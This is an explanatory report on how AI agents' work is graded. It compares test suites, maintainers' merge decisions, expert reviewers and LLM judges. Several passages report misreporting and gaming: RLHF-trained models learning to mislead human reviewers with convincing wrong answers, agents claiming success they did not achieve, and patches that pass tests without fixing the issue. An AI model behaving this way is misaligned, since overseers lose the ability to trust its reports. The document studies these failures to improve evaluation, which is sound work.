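None of the 15 reviewed pull requests was acceptable, but only 4 of them had passed the tests. The other 11 failed by both standards, so they aren't evidence that tests overrate an agent's work. Zero acceptable out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 60% among pull requests that pass the tests. Comparing the 38% test pass rate with the 0% acceptance rate therefore overstates the evidence.

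The faults METR found are more informative:

| Fault | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Pull requests that passed the tests tended to have a working main function, as expected. Passing seemed to have little connection with the other faults, which were about as common in pull requests that passed as in those that failed. Only four passed, so the exact percentages mean little. But there is also no obvious reason to expect a test of what a function returns to show whether the function is documented.

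A pull request that can't be merged as it is can still be useful. METR estimated that the four that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time people had taken to resolve the issues from scratch. METR calls these estimates very rough. The people who made the estimates had not written the original code, and a maintainer would also have to spend time finding the faults.

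Both projects are large and mature, with strict rules on documentation and testing. The same code might have been acceptable in a smaller project.

### METR's second review

METR published a much larger study in March 2026. Its reviewers were four active maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects. Two were from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI pull requests for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

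The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub as usual, either accepting each one or requesting changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. This matters because reviewers treat human and AI work differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about changes that had already passed a project's automated checks. For a change that only added tests, 79.5% were likely to accept a human's work without further explanation, compared with 61.5% for an AI's. METR's blinding was imperfect because AI code often has a recognisable style.

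To make allowances for the agents, METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been one of the most common faults in the earlier study. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks because they were looking at old versions of the code, but METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader.

Patches that had failed SWE-bench's tests counted as rejected, and correcting for METR's estimate of false rejections made little difference.

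#### Adjusting for the reviewers

Maintainers do not always agree about what to merge, so some of their rejections could reflect the reviewer more than the patch. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, a figure that raises questions about the reviewers too. METR uses it as the score that fully acceptable work would get, and divides each model's merge rate by it:

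adjusted merge rate = recorded merge rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below test scores. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. Together with the 68%, these two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

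| Standard | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench's tests | 58% |
| Maintainers' decisions, adjusted | 33% |
| Maintainers' decisions, as recorded | 23% |

So the maintainers rejected about 61% of the patches that had passed the tests, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR summarises this as roughly half.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they reject good human ones. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and accepted them more readily. The 68% would then be too high and the adjusted gap too wide. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. The tests overstate acceptability at either end of that range, but the sample is too small to support an estimate as precise as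 24.2 points.

METR also checked whether the maintainers were rejecting patches only over minor final details. The maintainers had estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores by this standard were still only about half their test scores.

All three projects showed the gap. After adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap may be due to higher standards in the project or to a stricter reviewer.

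#### Why the maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers gave a main reason each time they requested changes. Some patches did not fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without properly fixing the issue. Opus 4 gained little in its final merge rate, but many of its failures were less serious. It often wrote working but poor-quality code where 3.7 Sonnet would have failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

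The Decoder pointed out that maintainers rejected many patches for basic functional errors, not only for style. If a patch passed the tests without fixing the issue, the tests checked too little, and a better test might have caught the error. Part of the gap METR found therefore comes from the kind of inadequate tests that Yu and colleagues were trying to fix. Some of the functional objections may also have been wrong, since the maintainers had to judge old code without running it through the usual checks.

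### How far the result can be stretched

METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt at each issue and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments. Many of the complaints were about conventions, and better instructions might have prevented them. All the agents also used the same setup, from Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI upgraded that setup in February 2026 and found that scores improved significantly, but METR's patches predate the upgrade.

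The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Newer models score far higher on SWE-bench Verified, but the study doesn't show whether their merge rates have risen to match.

Across METR's five models, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean the tests were becoming more misleading. The evidence for this trend is weak. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

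The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further with the same data, concluding that models had not improved at programming for more than a year. It compared several curves with METR's merge rates and found that a flat line predicted them slightly better than a rising one. (The Brier score, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0100 for the flat line, against 0.0129.) Five models are too few to establish that conclusion. The choice of models also matters, as a reader replied under the post, because the series alternates between companies' flagship models and cheaper ones.

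### Whether tests should measure quality at all

Supporters of automated tests can reply that SWE-bench's tests were never meant to measure code quality, so they shouldn't be faulted for not measuring it. An evaluator who cares about quality can add a rubric for it, as Anthropic recommends.

METR accepts much of this. It says benchmarks are still useful for comparing models, and objects only to reading a score of 60% to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. But the reply applies only to the patches that maintainers rejected for their quality. It doesn't apply to patches that failed to fix the bug or broke other code, because SWE-bench's tests were meant to catch those failures.

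Tests can also measure more than the reply suggests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as a reason for building a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge the work. The benchmark automates several checks that reviewers normally do. Its grader checks the quality of an agent's own tests by running them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. It checks that a patch stays within the scope of the request by limiting which files the agent may change and by how much. Earlier graders left both checks to human reviewers, but neither requires human judgement each time.

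Other faults are harder to test for. One FrontierCode task requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle every warning that a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's present behaviour would reveal the fault. But if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

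FrontierCode fails a patch for this fault, though another maintainer might have merged the patch with a comment or fixed the fault in a minute. Quality criteria can reject useful work just as overly strict tests can, especially when the agent never sees the criteria. Lu and colleagues try to prevent this by having each task's author write a different valid solution and check that it passes.

### Stricter standards and newer models

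FrontierCode is the closest to a repeat of METR's study with 2026 models. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also decided which criteria are *blockers*, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets, including minor ones.

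In June 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and more blockers in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on it, 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The new version puts more weight on requirements that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and neighbouring code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

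The share of patches that a maintainer would accept must be at least as high as these scores, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose marks on minor criteria. But the scores can't show whether METR's gap has grown or shrunk, which would require a test-only score for the same patches and maintainers' decisions about each patch instead of criteria written in advance. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such products.

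*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and grades the agent's conduct as well as its code. Its 60 tasks are vague requests written by senior engineers, such as "Make this faster". Of the 374 rubric criteria that can fail an attempt, 203 (54%) do not concern whether the code works. For example, an agent can fail for not pointing out a risk that the request didn't mention, or for claiming to have run a check that it never ran. A password manager could have every requested feature and still display saved passwords in plain text.

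Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, the highest rate among 19 models. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, passed 32.2%. A gain of 20 percentage points is evidence against the idea that models are improving only at passing tests. The absolute numbers are less meaningful, since every task was built around something a leading model had got wrong. The published pass rates also don't separate broken code from working code that failed for other reasons.

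### Agents' code in real projects

In practice, maintainers merge a good deal of AI code, sometimes with faults that a strict reviewer would object to. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the AI agents' pull requests it studied, all of which reorganised existing Python code. Many of the merged changes introduced new Pylint warnings, often while removing old ones.

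The code also seems to hold up reasonably well after it is merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors, and tracked the merged changes for 90 days. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the human code. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin 1.3 times as often.

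These results from real projects do not contradict METR's, because people had already filtered the work. They chose which jobs to give an agent, and could ask for revisions or discard bad attempts before anyone else saw them. METR's maintainers saw single attempts at issues that nobody had chosen as suitable for an agent. METR's results are therefore better evidence of what a benchmark score means for an agent working alone, while the results from real projects better show what people and agents can produce together.

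A merge does not prove that the work succeeded, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make slow programs faster. Only one fix in nine included a performance test, and the study found no link between including a test and getting merged. Some of the agents' tests passed even on the original code. For this kind of task, a maintainer's approval is a poor substitute for timing the program before and after the change.

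## Whether human judgement is consistent and affordable enough to be the standard

METR's case against SWE-bench's tests relies on maintainers' judgement, but these maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches that their projects had already merged.

### Why maintainers sent back work their projects had merged

Taste is probably part of the explanation. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of their objections must have been to minor details. One maintainer may insist on a clearer variable name where a colleague would accept the existing one.

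The issues are old, so the maintainers may have applied stricter standards than their projects had at the time. They also couldn't run the project's usual automated checks or ask the author why the patch worked the way it did.

METR's data can't separate these causes, but each cause needs a different remedy. Using several reviewers tends to average out differences in taste, but it doesn't help with missing context, which affects every reviewer in the same way.

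Treating one reviewer's verdict as the truth distorts a score in a predictable way. If *t* is the share of an agent's work that is really acceptable, *r* the reviewer's false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate, then

recorded score = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

Suppose the grader rejects 32% of correct work (r), as the 47 patches suggest, and accepts no incorrect work (a = 0). A perfect agent would score 68%. Two agents whose true scores are 80% and 60% would score 54% and 41%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to less than 14.

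Dividing by 0.68, as METR does, fully corrects for reviewers rejecting good work only if they never accept bad work. If they accepted 10% of bad work, an agent that deserved a score of 50% would get 39%, and dividing by 0.68 would raise that to 57%. The false acceptance rate can't be estimated from the 47 patches because the projects had accepted all of them. In METR's small review of patches that failed the tests, maintainers would have merged a patch on only one of 27 issues, which is mildly reassuring. But bad patches that pass the tests are probably harder to recognise.

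### How often experts agree

Two GDPval experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Patwardhan and colleagues record a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, that counts as half an agreement, and two graders who chose at random would score at least 50%. Correcting for chance as kappa does reduces 71% agreement to 0.42 at most.

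On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators agreed on 94.4% of pass-or-fail verdicts, but they rejected nearly every deliverable. If they passed 5% of deliverables, for example, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.41.

Agreement may also fall as agents improve. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the Remote Labor Index to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

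People agree much more when the question is narrow. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three raters applied explicit pass-or-fail criteria and were unanimous on 99.7% of them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students used rubrics to decide whether agents had completed computer tasks, and kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. Kappa was 0.67 in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), where three social scientists judged the feasibility, credibility and consistency of AI-assisted research. Experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management, and reached only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

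Explicit criteria shift some of the disagreement to the writing of the criteria. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had annotators write their own rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. In one case, scores ranged from 0% to 100% depending on whose rubric the annotator used. So the near-perfect agreement in *MKA* is good evidence that people can apply a rubric consistently, but another expert might have written a different rubric.

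OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows a similar problem with classifying faults. When the investigator agents assigned a category of fault, the software engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The engineers were more likely to give a task several labels, which makes some overlap more likely. They also called more tasks broken, perhaps because they saw faults that the agents missed or were more willing to call an ambiguity a fault. The 74% compares engineers with agents, so it doesn't show how often the engineers agreed with each other.

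### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers' later grades can also be inconsistent with their earlier ones. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who use language models in their products. The practitioners graded a model's attempts to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

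Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted a criterion in this way and also wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of error. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

This supports the argument that professionals recognise good work more easily than they can specify it. It also means a reviewer may judge the first and last items in a batch by different standards. If the reviewer grades all of one agent's work before starting on another's, a change in the criteria will look like a difference between the agents. Mixing the agents' work together prevents this. Regrading the early items removes the inconsistency but takes time.

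The later criteria aren't necessarily better. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users who had already written criteria added more about formatting and readability once they saw outputs. The researchers ask whether the criteria had really drifted or the participants were reacting to those particular outputs. If they were reacting to the outputs, a rubric revised while grading one model might not suit the next.

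### Long transcripts

Reviewers of long transcripts often disagree about where a failure began. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science postgraduates read failed trials that averaged 156 steps and tried to find the earliest uncorrected error that caused each failure. Pairs of readers chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart.

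One of these trials shows why the task is hard. A travel-planning agent recorded a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. It later checked its budget and corrected a different mistake, but left the hotel total wrong. Someone who skimmed the later checks might reasonably conclude that the agent had verified the figures.

Annotators seem to agree less on longer transcripts. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave three annotators a similar job. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on τ²-bench transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on SWE-Bench Pro transcripts, which averaged 120. The longer transcripts also contained much more code, which may account for some of the drop.

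Finding the cause of a failure is harder than deciding whether a trial failed, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary grading. They matter most when the grade depends on the steps the agent took, as when a reviewer has to confirm that the agent asked permission before every refund and cannot miss a step.

They also don't measure fatigue. The closest test comes from METR (2026), whose maintainers reviewed patches in rounds and saw the same issues repeatedly. METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient. But the estimate is compatible with a change of about 6 points per round towards rejection or 9 towards acceptance, which could add up over several rounds.

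### Wrong work that looks right

Training can make a model's mistakes more convincing without making its work more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. People judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which, and had three minutes for a question about a long passage or ten minutes for a computer program.

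The training barely changed how often the models were right, but human approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points. The clearest effect was on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
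| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to follow, so the reviewers relied on running a few simple tests of their own. Incorrect programs written before the training typically failed the first of these tests, but some written after it passed them all. Like other low-coverage tests, the reviewers' tests checked too little to catch these errors.

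The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

The experiment used small models that are now old, and its reviewers were freelancers and students working under tight time limits. A GDPval expert with an hour should catch more, but a 2026 model can produce much more polished work. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for example, would fool a hurried reviewer.

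Experts can also miss errors in an AI system's assessments. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an LLM judge's reviews of teaching videos and asked experts to check the reviews. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. The low rate of false alarms suggests that they were too ready to accept what they read.

### What human grading costs

The time needed to grade a set of agents is roughly

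hours = tasks × agents × trials per task × reviewers per trial × hours per review

Grading one model on GDPval takes 1,980 comparisons of over an hour each, or about 2,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues' figures for the tasks' length and value imply an average wage of about $45 an hour. At that wage, grading would cost about $90,000 per model. Grading all seven models in the original study this way would have taken nearly 14,000 hours, though graders could save time by ranking several models' work together.

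Narrower checks are quicker. Annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), who looked for unsupported claims and citation mistakes in agents' research reports, needed about ten minutes per item. Labelling every step of a trial takes far longer:

| Study | What the reviewer does | Time per review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who is the Agent to Blame?* | Checks claims and citations | About 10 minutes | About 6 hours per annotator |
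| Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues | Compares a deliverable with a professional's | Up to 20 minutes | Up to 240 hours per agent |
| GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues | Compares deliverables blind | Over an hour | About 2,000 hours per model |
| OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues | Labels every step of a trial | 5 to 20 hours | Over 5,000 hours for 305 tasks |

Longer tasks take longer to review, and adding agents or trials multiplies the number of reviews because each attempt needs its own verdict. At ten minutes each, reading the 4,600 conversations from τ-bench's repeated trials would take about 770 hours. If every agent is compared with every other instead of with one baseline, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of agents, since 7 agents make 21 pairs and 14 make 91.

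The Center for AI Safety notes that the Remote Labor Index is becoming more expensive to score as models improve. A reviewer can reject a corrupted file in seconds, but has to look closely at work that is nearly professional. Human grading therefore tends to get slower at the same time as reviewers are likely to agree less.

### Making human grades more reliable

Supporters of expert review can accept most of this evidence and still defend human judgement as the standard, because averaging many verdicts largely cancels out random disagreements. If all 1,980 GDPval comparisons for a model were independent, the standard error of its win rate would be about 1.1 percentage points. Even if the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way, it would be only about 3.4 points. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that reviewers share, such as accepting a convincing wrong answer.

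Noisy labels can also be good enough to reveal a large difference between systems. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared six automatic methods for finding the causes of failures. They drew 10,000 random selections from their readers' conflicting labels, and the same method ranked first every time.

When several reviewers label each item, a majority vote settles most disagreements. Qi and colleagues obtained a usable label for 98.2% of their τ²-bench transcripts and 91.9% of the longer coding transcripts.

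But majority voting can also change the score. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training looked for major errors in each of 40 data analyses by AI agents. The average reviewer passed 69% of the analyses, and the majority passed 78%. These figures imply that at least ten analyses passed by two votes to one. In each of those cases the majority overruled a reviewer who objected, which makes the grade more accurate only if that reviewer was wrong.

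When reviewers disagree, another expert can adjudicate by examining the evidence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a comparison in which a human audit and an AI agent's audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides, so always siding with the human would have left some errors in place. Adjudicators can also remove items that have no clear answer. Zhang, Feng and colleagues excluded 60 of 1,200 transcripts after expert review because of unresolved ambiguity or inadequate labels. An adjudicator who sees only the disputed items will miss any mistake that both reviewers made.

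In the Remote Labor Index's second protocol, pairwise comparison, evaluators choose the better of two agents' deliverables or call a tie. They made the same choice 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements one evaluator picked a winner and the other called a tie. This makes the method useful for ranking agents, but the better of two deliverables may still be unacceptable to a client.

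**Tools for reviewers.** An LLM can direct reviewers to the relevant parts of a long transcript. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), the transcripts averaged 65,000 tokens, and the researchers considered it too slow to read each one without guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed likely errors, which a person verified or rejected. Reviewers may accept such suggestions too easily, as *EduPanel*'s experts did.

Pairs of annotators in *Failure as a Process* (2026) reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both people in each pair had started from the same draft by Claude, which makes their agreement harder to interpret. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reduced the risk of influencing their readers by giving them factual summaries for navigation, with no opinion about what had gone wrong.

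Wang and colleagues banned LLMs from their annotation. They had first asked experienced reviewers to comment on an annotator's labels, but the reviewers struggled to give comprehensive feedback on long trials. So they had each reviewer label the whole trial independently, and software then highlighted where the reviewer's labels differed from the annotator's. Kappa on those independent labels was between 0.85 and 0.99. People can evidently be very consistent even on long agent trials, but this requires paying two of them for hours of work on each trial.

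## Whether an LLM judge that agrees with people can be trusted

In several 2026 studies, LLM judges agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, and at far lower cost. But the judges' remaining errors may favour some agents over others, and the studies covered only agents whose work people had already graded, so the agreement may not hold for other agents.

### Inconsistency and bias

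A judge is *inconsistent* if it gives different verdicts on the same work, and *biased* if its errors lean one way, for example towards longer answers. Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces inconsistency, but it favours the verdict the judge usually gives, whether or not that verdict is correct. If a judge is right about a trial in 80% of runs, a majority of three runs will be right about 90% of the time, but if something in the trial misleads the judge in 80% of runs, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time.

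A judge can therefore be both very consistent and badly biased. Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly on the same comparisons, Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B model was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time, when 50% would have been fair.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the two problems with a simple subtraction. They change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, and count how many verdicts change. They also send the original prompt twice and count how many verdicts change anyway:

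excess = share changed by the irrelevant detail − share changed by repetition

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when it received the same prompt again. If swapping the order of the answers had changed 12%, only about 3 percentage points of that would count as bias.

### How large the biases are

#### Position and length

Position bias has shrunk in recent models. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the excess from swapping the order of two answers was 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 points for five judges from 2026.

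Other 2026 studies found larger effects, partly because they used older or smaller models. The task also matters. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges choose the better of two summaries, then choose again with the order swapped. The judges picked the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, for 24% to 53% of pairs. Two summaries of the same article are often about equally good, so position probably has more influence on the choice.

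Even the direction of a judge's position bias can change from one study to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the same position in both orders on 300 pairs, and chose the second position on 273 of those. An evaluator therefore can't measure the bias once and apply the same correction everywhere. The reliable remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and count the pair as a tie if it picks a different answer the second time, which doubles the cost. Most judges for agent tasks grade one trial at a time, so they don't have this problem.

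Length bias has also changed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Lukassen and colleagues padded answers and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, while all five 2026 judges penalized it, even when the padded answer was the better one. Some of that penalty may be justified, since padding makes an answer worse.

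#### The judge's own output

Measuring whether a model favours its own work is hard because a strong model's work may really be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how other models rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

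Much of LLM judges' preference for their own output seems to come from style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. The judges no longer favoured their own choices. But they raised the scores of choices labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false.

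The size of the bias varies widely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 percentage points. It also cites a study in which 20 judges compared pairs of outputs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family, but correcting for this did not substantially change how the models compared.

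*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference bias persists when judges grade with a rubric, and that on two of its benchmarks the bias grew with the length of the output. That is a concern for agents, whose output is often very long. Hong's study of Epoch AI's own work also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

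#### Confident reports of success

The bias that matters most for agents is probably leniency towards an agent that confidently reports success. Advani gave five LLM judges τ2-bench transcripts in which some agents had completed the task and others had only claimed to. A judge's score was the probability that it would find a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65.

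Phrases such as "successfully updated" raised a judge's completion score by 0.27 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale, whether or not the agent had finished. Advani tried removing the closing message, adding a checklist and supplying the full task specification, but none solved the problem. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, although it was trained on labelled trials from the same benchmark.

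This result is compatible with the high agreement in other studies because Advani's comparison left out most of the easy cases. An ordinary sample includes agents that crash, give up or admit they failed, and a judge can agree with people on these by marking them as failures. It can do that reliably and still be poor at catching failures that look like successes. All five of Advani's judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

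### Damaging a correct transcript

Evaluators can test a judge on agent work without human labels by breaking a transcript that they know to be correct. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, describes the method:

1. Start with a correct transcript, such as one in which an agent looks up the weather in Paris.
2. Make one change. The program might insert a call to a tool that does not exist, reverse the letters of "Paris", leave out a required argument, alter a tool's result or cut the transcript off halfway.
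3. Show the judge both versions and ask which is better, then ask again with the order reversed.
4. Count how often the judge prefers the undamaged version.

*BabelJudge* uses nine such changes and scores the judge on each separately, so an evaluator can learn, for example, that a judge notices invented tools but misses wrong arguments. One change only repeats steps, which tests whether the judge prefers a longer transcript that achieves nothing more.

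KC reports results only for ordinary text. One small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the undamaged English answer 81.5% of the time, but it gave the same verdict with the two answers in either order on only 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs. The method may also overstate a judge's accuracy on agent work, because seeing the two versions side by side makes the damage easier to spot.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a harder version in which the judge gets one transcript at a time. A scripted agent handled 100 requests correctly at a simulated customer-support desk, and a program then made 300 copies of the transcripts with one fault in each. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might issue a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

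One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of those four categories, which looks like partial success. But it could not have detected any of them, because the text it read was identical to that of the correct run. It flagged the correct originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting:

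discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

The judge scored zero on those faults by this measure. When the same model received the whole transcript and instructions to check each step, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 99% of all faults, but also every correct run, so it was useless as a judge.

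Even the better judge missed most faults in the reply itself. When the program added a promise the agent had no basis for making, the judge flagged only 9 of 50 cases. Taking the majority of three verdicts did not help.

These faults were artificial, and real agents make a different mix of mistakes. The experiment still shows why a judge's detection rate means little unless you also know its false-alarm rate on comparable good work.

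### Web agents under three graders

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges and rule-based graders with experts on real agents' mistakes. They collected 1,302 trials by four agents on five benchmarks of web tasks, such as shopping, posting on forums and using office software. Six experts decided whether each trial had succeeded. On a subset that a second expert also labelled, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time.

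Lù and colleagues then tested 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rules. They report *precision*, the share of passes that were real successes, and *recall*, the share of real successes that passed. The most precise judge, which ran on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were wrong. Its recall was 83.1%. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the successful trials.

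These opposite errors show up in the success rates on WebArena:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success on this benchmark, and the rules understated it. Lù and colleagues compare success rates on two other benchmarks, and the pattern there was similar, except that the judge understated the success of two agents on WorkArena++, a set of office tasks.

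The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on both WebArena and WorkArena++, as did the LLM judge, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. On WebArena, the judge scored Qwen2.5-VL 19 points higher than the experts did, but GPT-4o only 8 points higher. Self-preference can't explain this, since the judge was GPT-4o. Inflating every score equally would not change the ranking, but neither grader's errors were that even.

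The rules were often wrong because they required an exact answer. One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the rule accepted only the park's name.

The judge's mistakes often came from trusting the agent. In one trial, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the trial.

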